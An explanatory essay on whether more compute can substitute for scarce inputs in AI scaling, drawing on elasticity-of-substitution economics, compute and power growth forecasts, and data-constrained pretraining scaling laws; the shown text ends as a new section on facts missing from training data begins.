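# Hard floors in AI scaling: where more of one input cannot replace another

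## What does it mean for one AI input to be irreplaceable?

A hard floor in AI scaling is the minimum amount of one input needed to achieve a given result, no matter how much of the other inputs is available. Scaling means improving AI systems by increasing their inputs, which include compute, data, parameters, memory, time and human research. Compute is the amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP (one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers). Data, for a language model, is mostly text. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. Memory holds those numbers and has to deliver them to the chip's arithmetic units quickly enough. Training takes time, often months, and answering a question takes time too. Human researchers develop the methods and run experiments to find out which ones work.

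A developer who is short of one input can often use more of another instead. Suppose a firm wants a model to work out a customer's tax. A large model, with many parameters, may produce the right figure straight away. A small model may reach the same figure if it first writes out its working line by line, or if the firm runs it ten times and takes the most common answer. The firm is then substituting compute for parameters, since the small model needs less memory but uses more compute on each question.

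Replacing one input with another can take an enormous amount of the second. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who has written a series of essays on AI scaling, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that each halving of a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. This means the error falls roughly as compute to the power −0.05, because a million to the power 0.05 is about 2. That exchange rate is very poor, but it isn't a floor, because anyone who could find a million times as much compute would still halve the error. Where there is a floor, extra compute helps less and less, or not at all, and the total improvement never passes a certain level. The two are easy to confuse in practice because a poor enough exchange rate also stops people from going further.

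### How easily one input replaces another

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which Joseph Stiglitz explained in a chapter on natural resources for Smith's collection *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered* (1979). It is the percentage by which producers change the ratio in which they use two inputs when one becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to the other. The elasticity is 0 if the ratio does not change at all, because the inputs work only in fixed proportions, such as one steering wheel per car. It is infinite if producers drop the more expensive input altogether.

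The standard formula with a constant elasticity, which Stiglitz gave in a slightly longer form in a footnote, is

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, K is the input that can grow, such as compute, and L is the scarce input. The weight a lies between 0 and 1, and r, which is at most 1, determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r), which follows from how a producer chooses inputs. An extra unit of K adds aK^(r−1)Y^(1−r) to output, and an extra unit of L adds (1 − a)L^(r−1)Y^(1−r). A producer who wants the most output for the money buys inputs until the ratio of these two gains equals the ratio of the two prices, so the price ratio equals [a/(1 − a)] × (K/L)^(r−1). K/L is therefore proportional to the price ratio raised to the power −1/(1 − r). If the price of K rises by 1 percent, K/L falls by about 1/(1 − r) percent.

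An elasticity below 1 means that r is negative. A very large number raised to a negative power is close to zero, so as K grows without limit the term aK^r vanishes, and what remains is

Y = (1 − a)^(1/r) × L

However much K a producer uses, output stays below a ceiling of L × (1 − a)^(1/r), which only more L can raise. This also sets a floor on L, the scarce input, because a producer needs more than Y × (1 − a)^(−1/r) of it to reach an output Y.

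If a = 0.5 and K = L = 1, output is 1. With L held at 1 and an elasticity of 0.5 (r = −1), unlimited K only doubles output. At an elasticity of 0.1 (r = −9), it adds about 8 percent. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of KL, which has no ceiling.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the K | Output with 1,000 times the K | Output with unlimited K |
|---|---|---|---|
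| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 16.6 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 | no ceiling |

Output can have a ceiling even when the scarce input is not as strictly irreplaceable as a car's steering wheel, the case in the top row. At an elasticity of 0.5, producers swap a fair amount of one input for the other when prices move, yet the most they can ever gain from K is a factor of 2, and they have nearly all of that after the first tenfold increase. At 0.9, the ceiling is 512, but a thousandfold increase in K takes output only to about 17, and for a long time nobody could tell from the results that there was a ceiling at all. So a ceiling exists if and only if the elasticity is below 1, and how far below determines whether anyone will reach it.

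Stiglitz himself pointed out that the formula assumes the elasticity is the same at every mixture of inputs, which may not hold in real production. Capital might replace a resource easily while the resource is abundant, but only with great difficulty once it runs low. Or replacement might look hard today, until severe scarcity pushes producers to switch to a completely different technology that doesn't need the resource. The ceiling depends on the elasticity when L is very small relative to K, but economists can only measure elasticity at mixtures that people have actually used. This limitation applies to every estimate for AI, including economists' estimates for compute and human researchers.

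### Logic, physics and present methods

Some floors are logical or informational. Any program that has to find the largest number in an unsorted list must look at every entry, because one it skips could be the largest. Other floors are physical. Light needs about 10 milliseconds to cross 3,000 kilometres, so a message between two data centres that far apart cannot arrive sooner. The remaining floors are method-dependent, which means they hold for a given algorithm or design and move when somebody finds a better one.

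Floors can be sorted by whether a better algorithm could move them. If a better algorithm could move a floor, that floor reflects the current state of the art and may be gone next year.

It is easy to mistake a limit of one method for a law that applies to every method. In September 2026, researchers at the research institute Epoch AI timed how long chatbots took to start answering as the prompt got longer. The results appear on *AI scaling*, the institute's page on the growth of AI. For two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the wait grew with the square of the prompt's length, so a prompt ten times as long meant a wait about a hundred times as long. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, the wait grew almost in proportion to the prompt's length. Someone who had timed only GPT-5.6 could have concluded that the wait must grow with the square for any model. Proportional growth is much closer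 to a real minimum, since a model that might need any word of a document has to process every word at least once.

In the formula, a better method multiplies the scarce input, which Stiglitz called resource-augmenting technical progress. If engineers learn to get q times as much use out of each unit of L, output is the same as if there were qL of it, and the ceiling rises by a factor of q. A floor is method-dependent if q can keep growing, and logical or physical if q has a maximum. An algorithm that gets more out of each unit of K does not change the ceiling.

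The question of whether an input is irreplaceable must be about the whole result, not one operation within it. No algorithm can shorten the 10-millisecond minimum delay per message, but the number of messages is a design choice, and an algorithm that sends one message instead of a hundred cuts the total delay from a second to 10 milliseconds. The question can't always be answered with confidence. A logical floor comes with a proof, as with the unsorted list. Without a proof, the evidence is usually only that people have tried and failed, which is weaker evidence than it seems to the people who tried.

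### The same argument about oil and copper

Economists fought over all this fifty years ago. *The Limits to Growth*, a report of 1972, warned that depletion and pollution could end economic growth in collapse. Robert Solow and Stiglitz, both theorists of growth, criticised the report strongly and built models in which machines and technical progress make up for a dwindling flow of natural resources. Couix (2019), in *Natural resources in the theory of production*, a history of the dispute, sets out the algebra. Solow used the production function

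Q = K^α R^β L^γ, with α + β + γ = 1

where K is capital, R is the flow of resources and L now stands for labour. The elasticity here is exactly 1. Without any resources there is no output, yet the smallest flow will do if there is enough capital, and Solow proved that a constant level of consumption can last for ever on a finite stock, provided that α is greater than β. Below an elasticity of 1 the result falls apart. Output per unit of resource then has some maximum m, so a finite stock S can yield at most m × S over the whole of history, and a finite total spread over endless years comes to nothing per year.

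Solow said openly that he chose the case without a maximum because the alternatives made the problem trivial. Couix objects that he settled the matter by convenience and mathematical interest, when it called for some understanding of how production works.

Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, commenting on Stiglitz's chapter in Smith's volume, called the argument a "conjuring trick". Machines are made of resources, he wrote, so a society that keeps accumulating capital uses up the resources that capital was supposed to replace. Capital and labour work on material but cannot create it. They can only reduce waste, which cannot fall below zero. His former student Herman Daly renewed the criticism in 1997. In a passage Couix quotes, Daly said that under Solow's and Stiglitz's assumptions, a cook could make a cake a thousand times bigger from the same ingredients by stirring faster and using bigger bowls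 and ovens.

Stiglitz (1997), in *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*, answered that nobody takes the infinite future of these models seriously, and that they concern the next 50 or 60 years. Within that span, more precise machines built from abundant materials reduce the waste of scarce ones. He also argued that output should be measured by the value of the service it provides, not by its weight. Making a pound of aluminium will always take a pound of aluminium, but a drinks can holds the same drink with much less aluminium than it did a few years before, and a pocket calculator weighing a few ounces does sums that once took many pounds of machinery.

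Georgescu-Roegen's point about machines is weaker than it looks because, as Couix notes, new capital in Solow's model already comes out of output that used up resources. The material minimum is harder to dismiss, since a kilogram of cake does need a kilogram of ingredients. But physics sets that minimum in kilograms and joules, and neither Georgescu-Roegen nor Daly showed how to derive a minimum per unit of value from it. Even Robert Ayres, whom Couix counts among the ecological economists, doubted that there is a finite limit to the services a given material can provide. Couix concludes that neither side proved its case, which seems right.

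Claims about AI have the same problem with units. Researchers can prove limits on seconds per message or bytes per word, but extending those proofs to "capability" is much harder, because a designer may reach the same capability with fewer messages and fewer bytes. A claim that some input has a floor therefore needs an outcome defined narrowly enough for the limit to apply to it.

Stiglitz's 1979 chapter also sets strict conditions for a scarcity to be serious. The resource must be in short supply relative to current use, and impossible to renew or recycle. It must be essential, with no existing substitute and no prospect of developing one. And users must already be using it almost as efficiently as possible. Training text is not used up by reading, so it is easy to reuse, though a second reading may not be worth as much as the first. Stiglitz also demanded that pessimists who foresee a serious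 shortage soon show convincingly that elasticities are low and that helpful technical change is unlikely. Georgescu-Roegen complained that this put the burden of proof on the pessimists, when the optimists had not shown that the elasticities were high. His complaint is fair, and it applies to AI too. An optimist who says that compute will replace every other input is making a claim about an elasticity, and should give some evidence for it.

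### When a floor starts to bind

Stiglitz's appeal to the next 50 or 60 years was a real argument, because a floor can exist without affecting anyone alive today. A floor binds, meaning it limits results, only once the need for the scarce input has caught up with the supply.

The date follows from three numbers. Call the present supply divided by the present need the slack. Let the need grow at a rate g and the supply at a rate h, where each rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple (for something that doubles each year, ln 2, or about 0.69). After t years the need has grown by e^(gt) and the supply by e^(ht), and the need catches up when e^((g−h)t) equals the slack. So

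t = ln(slack) / (g − h)

In a made-up example, the supply of some input is eight times the need, the need doubles every year, and the supply stays fixed. The need catches up with the supply after t = ln 8 / ln 2 = 3 years. If the supply also grows by half each year, this takes a little over 7 years. If the supply grows at least as fast as the need, the floor never binds.

The slack enters the formula only through its logarithm, so even a large error in estimating it changes these dates fairly little. If the supply is actually ten times the estimate, and the need grows fourfold a year while the supply stays flat, the floor binds about 20 months later than predicted. Errors in the growth rates matter much more, especially when the two rates are close, because the formula then divides by a small difference.

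The need may also grow more slowly than compute. If a task needs data in proportion to the square root of compute, quadrupling compute each year only doubles the need for data. The rule also assumes that growth continues. In the invented example, if the doubling stops after two years, the need has reached half the supply, and the floor has no effect while the pause lasts.

### How fast the inputs are growing, and who expects that to end

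In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At their peaks, mobile phone adoption grew 2-fold a year and human genome sequencing 3.3-fold. At fourfold growth a year, the millionfold increase in compute that Ord says is needed to halve the error would take about ten years.

The supply of chips has been growing more slowly than that. By Epoch AI's October 2026 count, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after growing faster in 2023. The record for the largest AI data centre has risen more quickly, doubling every seven months since August 2024, or growing about 3.3 times a year. Spending has risen at a similar rate. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is growing 4 times a year and OpenAI's 3 times.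 Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

A few firms can outgrow the world's supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of global AI compute in 2025, which is a slack of between 3.3 and 5. If their compute grows at Anthropic's rate of 4 times a year while the world total grows at 2.5, the timing rule implies that they would be using every AI chip in the world 2.6 to 3.4 years later, around 2028. At OpenAI's rate of 3 times a year, it would take 6.6 to 8.8 years. These estimates are rough because they treat growth in spending as growth in compute, although a dollar buys more calculation each year, and assume other users give up all their compute. Both simplifications make the date later than it should be. The firms' growth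 must eventually slow towards that of the chip supply.

Raw compute is also an imperfect measure of what chips deliver. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while the compute behind it grew 2.6 times. Capacity may still fall short of demand, because Epoch's researchers had estimated in May that demand for tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, was rising much faster than supply.

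Electric power is the main concern in most of these studies. In April 2025, Epoch AI projected that if existing trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts, as PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reported. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* put the capacity of all AI data centres in the United States at about 5 gigawatts at the time of writing, with demand split about equally between training, experiments and answering users. Epoch AI's 2024 study, as summarised by The Decoder, estimated that a training run in 2030 could draw 1 to 5 gigawatts from a local power supply, or 2 to 45 gigawatts if it were spread over distant sites. These figures imply that the 2030 supercomputer would either need more power at one site than the 2024 study estimated or have to be spread over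 several sites.

The other main concern in that study was chips, with bottlenecks at the end of the production line in advanced packaging, which joins a processor and its memory into one unit, and in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor. The study still concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute of OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4, would likely be feasible by 2030.

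Forecasters disagree about when the growth will slow, partly because they are not all forecasting the same thing. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* expects compute, investment, data, hardware and energy to keep growing exponentially until 2030. It considers the most likely causes of an earlier slowdown to be a shift in investor sentiment, tight regulation, or a shortage of chips or energy. It also says growth could speed up if AI takes over much of AI research. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by about 2029, nobody will be able to pay for the current pace, and training compute will grow 3 to 4 times more slowly than it does now. If training compute now grows 4 times a year, it would then grow about 1.4 to 1.6 times a year. The post also expects natural text to run short at around the same date.

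Early in 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in AI progress. He expects a lot of new compute but questions how much progress it will bring, because the cost of gains from longer reasoning rises very rapidly, and training by trial and error works only for skills where answers can be checked.

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, counters that better algorithms multiply effective compute by about 3 each year and better hardware by another 1.4. Together they give a tenfold gain every 1.6 years, even if spending stops rising as a share of the economy. This is a good answer to the claim that progress must stop when spending stops rising, but a weaker one to the problem of a hard floor. Effective compute is K, and when the elasticity is below 1, no amount of K can raise output past the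 limit set by the scarce input. Better algorithms raise that limit only if they let the same amount of the scarce input produce more.

For most of the inputs, the years up to 2030 matter most. Four more years of fourfold annual growth would multiply compute by 256. If the supply of an input stays fixed and the need for it rises in proportion to compute, its floor will bind before the end of 2030 if its slack today is less than 256. If the need rises with the square root of compute, the threshold is 16. Once compute growth slows to 1.5 times a year, floors take longer to bind. When the need rises in proportion to compute, a remaining slack of 10 lasts nearly six years at that rate, compared with 20 months at the earlier one.

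## Can more compute make up for a shortage of training text?

A language model learns mostly by predicting the next token in a large body of text. Researchers score its predictions by their loss, which is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. At a loss of 3.43, the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 3 percent.

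A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss from the size of the model and the amount of text. The best-known one dates from 2022, when Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes and then built a larger one, Chinchilla, according to the results. The formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, each read once. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because the next word is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by having too small a model, and B/D^β is the loss added by having too little text.

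Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed amount of text can spend extra compute only on a larger model. As N grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and the loss approaches E + B/D^β. The developer cannot get the loss below that value without more text.

### The minimum text for a given loss

Hoffmann's team fitted the constants badly because its software stopped too early, as Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, discovered. They recovered 240 of the training runs from the colours of the points in a published chart, fitted the formula again and got

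L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Suppose a developer wants a loss within 0.1 of E. Even with unlimited parameters, the last term must be no more than 0.1, so D must be at least (2085.43/0.1)^(1/0.3658), or about 640 billion tokens. Real models need more than that because having a finite number of parameters also adds to their loss.

| Parameters | Unique tokens needed | Training compute (FLOP) |
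|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 65 trillion | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 700 billion | 2.2 trillion | 9.4 × 10^24 |
| 7 trillion | 1.05 trillion | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| Unlimited | 640 billion | Unlimited |

The first tenfold increase in model size cuts the text needed by almost 97 percent and also reduces compute. The second only halves the text needed and takes nearly five times as much compute. There is also a floor on model size, because no amount of text is enough for a model with fewer than about 39 billion parameters.

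These figures depend heavily on the constants. Hoffmann's original constants give a minimum of 4.8 trillion tokens, more than seven times as much. The figure of 640 billion tokens is also an extrapolation. The largest models behind the fit had about 16 billion parameters, at which the parameter term is still 0.14, so none of them came near the limit.

The avoidable part of the loss, A/N^α + B/D^β, has the same shape as the bracket in the constant-elasticity formula, with −α and −β in place of r. If both exponents were 0.35, the elasticity of substitution between parameters and text would be 1/(1 + 0.35), or 0.74. With the re-fitted exponents, it lies between 0.73 and 0.74, depending on the mixture. A ceiling requires an elasticity below 1, but this result is weaker evidence for a ceiling than it looks, because any formula that adds two such terms has an elasticity below 1, whatever the constants.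 Hoffmann's team assumed a ceiling when it chose the formula, and the fit only estimates how high it is.

If the formula is right, unlimited model size would roughly halve the avoidable loss. When a developer divides compute between parameters and text in the best way, the two avoidable terms are nearly equal, and an infinitely large model removes the parameter term. A developer with plenty of text would need about 56 times the compute for the same improvement, because the avoidable loss then falls in proportion to compute to the power −0.178. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), Epoch AI's study of text supplies, puts the gain at up to a hundredfold before a plateau. If compute grows fourfold a year, that is about three years of progress, and getting all of it would take an infinitely large model.

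### Unlimited compute on 200 million tokens

Developers can also train a model on the same text more than once, which the formula leaves out. To find out how much this helps, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, looked for the lowest loss they could reach with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of web text, a tiny amount by current standards.

The researchers started with the usual approach of repeating the text and enlarging the model. Both helped at first, but eventually the extra compute made the models worse. After enough passes, a model with 300 million parameters began to overfit, memorising its training text and getting worse at predicting new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even though the researchers had tuned the number of passes for each size.

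The main remedy was weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step and so makes memorising harder. The customary value is 0.1, but the larger models did best at 3.2. Once the team had tuned weight decay, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data together, every increase in model size lowered the loss. The loss closely followed 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, with N in billions of parameters, so an infinitely large model would reach 3.43.

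Kim and colleagues next trained several models separately on the same text, each with different random starting values and the text in a different order, and averaged their predictions. Three models with 300 million parameters each got below 3.43, which no single model of any size could do under the previous recipe. One explanation they cite is that text often contains several usable clues to the next word. A single model tends to rely on one of them, while separately trained models rely on different ones.

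Each model in a group did best with more passes over the training text and less weight decay than a lone model, because averaging offsets some of the overfitting. Finally, the team let both the number of models and the size of each grow without limit.

| Method | Estimated best loss on 200 million tokens |
|---|---|
| Usual recipe | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, ever larger model | 3.43 |
| Ever more models of 300 million parameters | 3.34 |
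| The same, with settings tuned for groups | 3.27 |
| Ever more and ever larger models | 3.17 |

By their estimate, the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17. Most of these limits are extrapolations, and the last is an extrapolation from other extrapolations, based on only four model sizes. The gain is still large without extrapolation. A group of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each matched the usual recipe trained on 3.75 times as much text.

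Each improvement in method lowered the limit, but none removed it. This is Stiglitz's resource-augmenting progress, so the minimum amount of text needed to reach a given loss depends on the method. The savings in text must end somewhere, because 200 million tokens contain a limited amount of information, but none of these experiments shows where.

A developer can keep most of the gains while running only one model for each answer. Kim and colleagues used a group of eight models to generate new text, then trained a single model of 300 million parameters on a mixture of that text and the original, which kept 83 percent of the group's advantage. More surprisingly, a model trained partly on text from another model of the same size reached about 3.43, the limit for single models of any size. Other researchers have found that models get worse when trained on machine-generated text, but Kim and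 colleagues avoided this by keeping the real text in the mixture.

They also gave an existing model extra training in mathematics. A group of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent on three tests, against 39.2 percent for a single model trained on the full 73 billion. This comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the single model used another team's default settings. Smaller batches and repeated passes alone raised the average on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 35.8 percent.

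A public competition has since pushed the saving further. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text and as much compute as they like, and the lowest loss wins (Xu, Wu and colleagues, *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, 2026). In March 2026, the organisers announced a tenfold saving in text (qlabs.sh, *NanoGPT Slowrun*, 2026). Ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each, trained on the 100 million tokens, matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens. Together, the ten models have 180 parameters for every token of text, while the Chinchilla recipe has one parameter for every 20 tokens. The result comes from the organisers, and the size of the saving depends on how good their standard model was.

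### Formulas for repeated text

Several teams have tried to turn such results into new scaling laws. Most start from a law that Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues published in 2023. It treats each further reading of a text as worth less than the one before, so the total value of repetition approaches a cap. But the law cannot represent loss rising again, as it does when a model overfits.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for overfitting. With U unique tokens and R passes after the first, the simplest version is

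L = E + A/N^α + B/[U(1 + R)]^β + P × R × N/U

The third term counts a repeated token as if it were new, but the last term is a penalty that grows with each pass over the text, and it grows faster when the model is large or the text is small. Compute alone therefore can't bring the loss down to E, because more passes raise the penalty, and so does a larger model unless the developer gives up the extra passes. Past a certain budget, the best use of compute is to train a larger model with fewer passes.

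To test this, they trained the models that different laws predicted would be best. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, their law gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes, while Muennighoff's gave 950 million parameters and 7 passes. The larger model did better, with a perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) of 17.7 against 19.3. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the penalty constant P by about 70 percent, which fits what Kim's team saw. The higher weight decay also made single-pass training worse, so it helped only when compute was plentiful relative to text.

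Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, correct another oddity of the Chinchilla formula, in which the loss becomes infinite as the text shrinks to nothing. A model that has learned nothing has a finite loss, L0, because it can always guess evenly among all tokens. Their law runs between E and L0:

L = E + (L0 − E) × h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/D^δ

T is the number of tokens read, including repeats, and D is the number of unique tokens. Unlimited compute removes the middle term of h. Increasing the model's size then shrinks the first term but enlarges the third, so the best size is proportional to D^(δ/(α+γ)), and larger models do worse. At that size, the sum of these two terms is proportional to D^(−αδ/(α+γ)), so only more unique text can lower the limit. In 16 of 18 tests, which covered language, images and physics, this law predicted runs left out of the fit more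 accurately than its rivals did.

The existence of a best model size seems to contradict Kim and colleagues' finding that larger models kept improving. The training recipes probably explain the difference, since Bryant and Liu fit their law to one recipe at a time, while Kim's team strengthened weight decay as the models grew. If so, overfitting in large models comes largely from poor settings, and with good settings performance levels off as models grow rather than getting worse.

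*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) also proposes a scaling law with a cap. The law gives each repeated or paraphrased token a value between 0 and 1 relative to a fresh token, and replaces D with the total. The value added by these derived tokens cannot exceed R* times the original text, however many a developer adds. The law divides training into three regimes. In the compute-bound regime, more passes or paraphrases still lower the loss. In the data-bound regime, they no longer do, and only fresh text helps. In the model-bound regime, fresh text does not help either, and the developer needs a larger model.

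The cap on repetition, R*, shrinks quickly with scale. At 20 tokens per parameter, the fitted constants give an R* of about 19 for a model with 14 million parameters and 4 for one with 600 million. If the law held at 70 billion parameters, R* would be about 0.6, so endless repetition would be worth no more than 60 percent extra text. Nearly all of the decline comes from the increase in training text, because model size has little net effect when the amount of text is fixed.

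Xu and colleagues object to the way the Chinchilla formula simply adds its terms. Adding them implies that going from 100 million tokens to 400 million lowers the loss by the same amount for every model, but in their experiments the gain grew with model size. Small models could not use the extra text. Their alternative, SoftQ, lets whichever input is scarcer dominate:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

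The formula has five constants, as Chinchilla's does. Its typical error in predicting the 400-million-token runs was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for Chinchilla's, and it fitted Kim's published runs about five times as closely as Chinchilla's did. *Skaling* (August 2026) also links model size and text. On one large published set of runs, it cuts the error in extrapolating to larger models by about two-thirds, though the improvement for the most distant runs is slight.

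SoftQ also has a limit, which Xu and colleagues put at 0.306 + 2.249/U^0.125 for an infinitely large model, with U in billions of tokens. They also lowered it by hiding random tokens in the training text as an extra exercise. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times the text.

### What small models can show

All these experiments are small, because researchers have to train hundreds of models to fit a law.

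| Study | Largest model in the fit | Most unique text |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 1.4 billion parameters | 1.6 billion tokens |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 1 billion parameters | 6 billion tokens |
| Qin and colleagues | 600 million parameters | 30 billion tokens |
| Xu and colleagues | 1.4 billion parameters | 400 million tokens |

In experiments on small models, different teams using different collections of text found that repetition loses its value, that weight decay helps a great deal, and that the amount of unique text still sets a limit after all the tuning. Their agreement is good evidence for the mechanism, but experiments this small don't reliably show how large the effect is at the frontier, where developers use trillions of tokens.

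Qin and colleagues tested extrapolation by fitting their law to models of 14 and 30 million parameters and using it to predict the loss of models of up to 600 million. The typical error was about 8 percent of the loss. On a loss of 3.4 that is 0.27, as large as the gap between Kim's best single-model limit and the limit for groups. The test covered a twentyfold increase in size, much smaller than the increase needed to reach a frontier model.

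The laws also disagree about E. SoftQ puts it at 0.31, while Kim's extrapolations to unlimited text put it between 1.89 and 1.96. Differences in how the two teams split text into tokens could explain some of that gap, but hardly a factor of six. Each law fits its own team's data, but neither team measured losses close enough to E to determine its value.

For frontier models, the most important disagreement is whether the savings continue at scale. Kim and colleagues found roughly the same savings at every amount of text from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens and expect them to continue. In Qin's law, the value of repetition falls steadily as the amount of text grows. Qin's team did not test groups of models, so both could be partly right, with repetition helping less at scale while averaging continues to help. Settling this would take a series of training runs on tens or hundreds of billions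 of unique tokens, with weight decay tuned for each run.

### When the text runs out

Villalobos and colleagues estimated in June 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of public text good enough for training, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure allows for training on the same text more than once. They were 80 percent confident that developers would be using all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

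The timing rule gives a similar answer. If compute grows fourfold a year, the best amount of text, which rises with roughly the square root of compute, doubles each year. Web text grows by only about 3 percent a year, a figure that Kim and colleagues cite. For a starting point, take Meta's Llama 3-70B, released in April 2024. Villalobos and colleagues describe it as overtrained tenfold, meaning that it read about ten times the usual 20 tokens per parameter, or 14 trillion tokens in all. The slack was then 300/14, or about 21, and

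t = ln 21.4/(ln 2 − ln 1.03) = 4.6 years

That puts the date in late 2028. A stock of 100 trillion tokens would bring it forward to spring 2027, and one of 1,000 trillion would delay it to autumn 2030. The yearly growth of the web delays the date by only about two months.

Developers' choices matter more. Overtraining produces a smaller model that is cheaper to run, so a firm with many users has reason to overtrain more. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that fivefold overtraining would use up the stock of training text by 2027, and hundredfold overtraining by 2025. A fivefold saving in text like Kim's would make the stock last about two and a half years longer if it worked at full scale.

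The allowance for repetition may be too generous. Villalobos and colleagues raised their estimate of the stock by a factor of 2 to 5 after Muennighoff's team showed that models could train on repeated text without much loss. If Qin's law holds at frontier scale, repetition adds almost nothing to a dataset of hundreds of trillions of tokens, and the estimate falls to between 60 and 150 trillion. The timing rule then gives a date between mid-2026 and late 2027. Because this extrapolates to ten thousand times the size of Qin's largest dataset, it is more a reason to widen the range than a new forecast.

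In 2022, the same group wrongly predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It had assumed that books and scientific papers made up about half of this text, but later work showed that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material. That finding alone raised the group's estimate of the supply fivefold. Researchers including Qin and Xu still cited the 2024 study in 2026 as a source on the limited supply of text.

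If compute growth slowed to 1.5 times a year once developers were using half the stock of training text, the other half would last about four years, compared with one year at the present rate.

Running out of new text would not stop progress at once, because developers could still enlarge their models. By the re-fitted Chinchilla formula, with 300 trillion training tokens, a shortage of data would add only about 0.01 to the loss. But it is hard to tell how much ability that 0.01 represents, because the loss is an average over all tokens and gives little weight to rare ones. If a model badly mispredicts one token in a million, adding 5 to the loss on that token, the average rises by only 0.000005, even though that token might be the decisive step in a proof.

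### What developers did instead

Developers are already trying to get more from the text they have. They filter out poor pages, repeat the best material and add specialised collections on subjects such as mathematics late in training. Lovelace and colleagues take these habits as a sign that good text is now the bottleneck, even though raw text remains abundant. The shortage is clearer in specialised fields, where developers often have enough compute to train on far more text than is available.

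Another response is to train on synthetic data, which is text written by a model. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues judged that it had reliably improved models only in narrow areas such as mathematics and programming. Qin and colleagues later measured how well it replaces fresh text. They had a model with 1.7 billion parameters rewrite each document up to 16 times, in formats such as a set of questions or a table. At 20 tokens per parameter, training on these paraphrases worked better than repeating the original documents for models with fewer than about 50 million parameters, but worse for models with more than about 190 million. Extrapolating from these results, they expect paraphrases to be useless for models with 7 billion parameters or more.

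This result is discouraging for paraphrasing, and it may even overstate the benefit. The model that wrote the paraphrases had learned from a much larger body of text, so some of its knowledge may have reached the small models through them. But Qin's team tested only one modest paraphrasing model and four styles. A stronger model that works out the steps a textbook skips might add more, although it could not supply facts that none of its own sources contain.

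Laboratories have also turned to reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Because the model produces its own training text, the developer needs problems and a way to score answers instead of trillions of tokens of prose, which is why the method has gone furthest in mathematics and programming. To widen the range of problems, firms pay doctors, lawyers, programmers and other experts to write problems, model answers and marking schemes. Villalobos and colleagues had expected something like this, since laboratories were spending far more on compute than on data and could afford to shift some spending to data.

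Scores on mathematics and programming tests kept rising quickly through 2025 and 2026, with no general slowdown attributable to a shortage of text. For those skills, at least, the supply of public text has not been the limiting factor. The scores are weaker evidence about the scaling laws, which describe how well a model predicts ordinary human writing. Reinforcement learning optimizes for a different result, and it starts with a model already trained on a great deal of that writing.

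## Can any amount of compute supply a fact that no data record?

More compute can make up for some missing text when the aim is to lower average loss, because a model can often learn much the same things from different texts. But it may not be able to supply a particular missing fact. Suppose a woman has never told anyone outside her family her birthday, and no document available to a developer mentions it. Grammar, history and arithmetic give no clue to the date, so a model trained on everything else people have written could only guess, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

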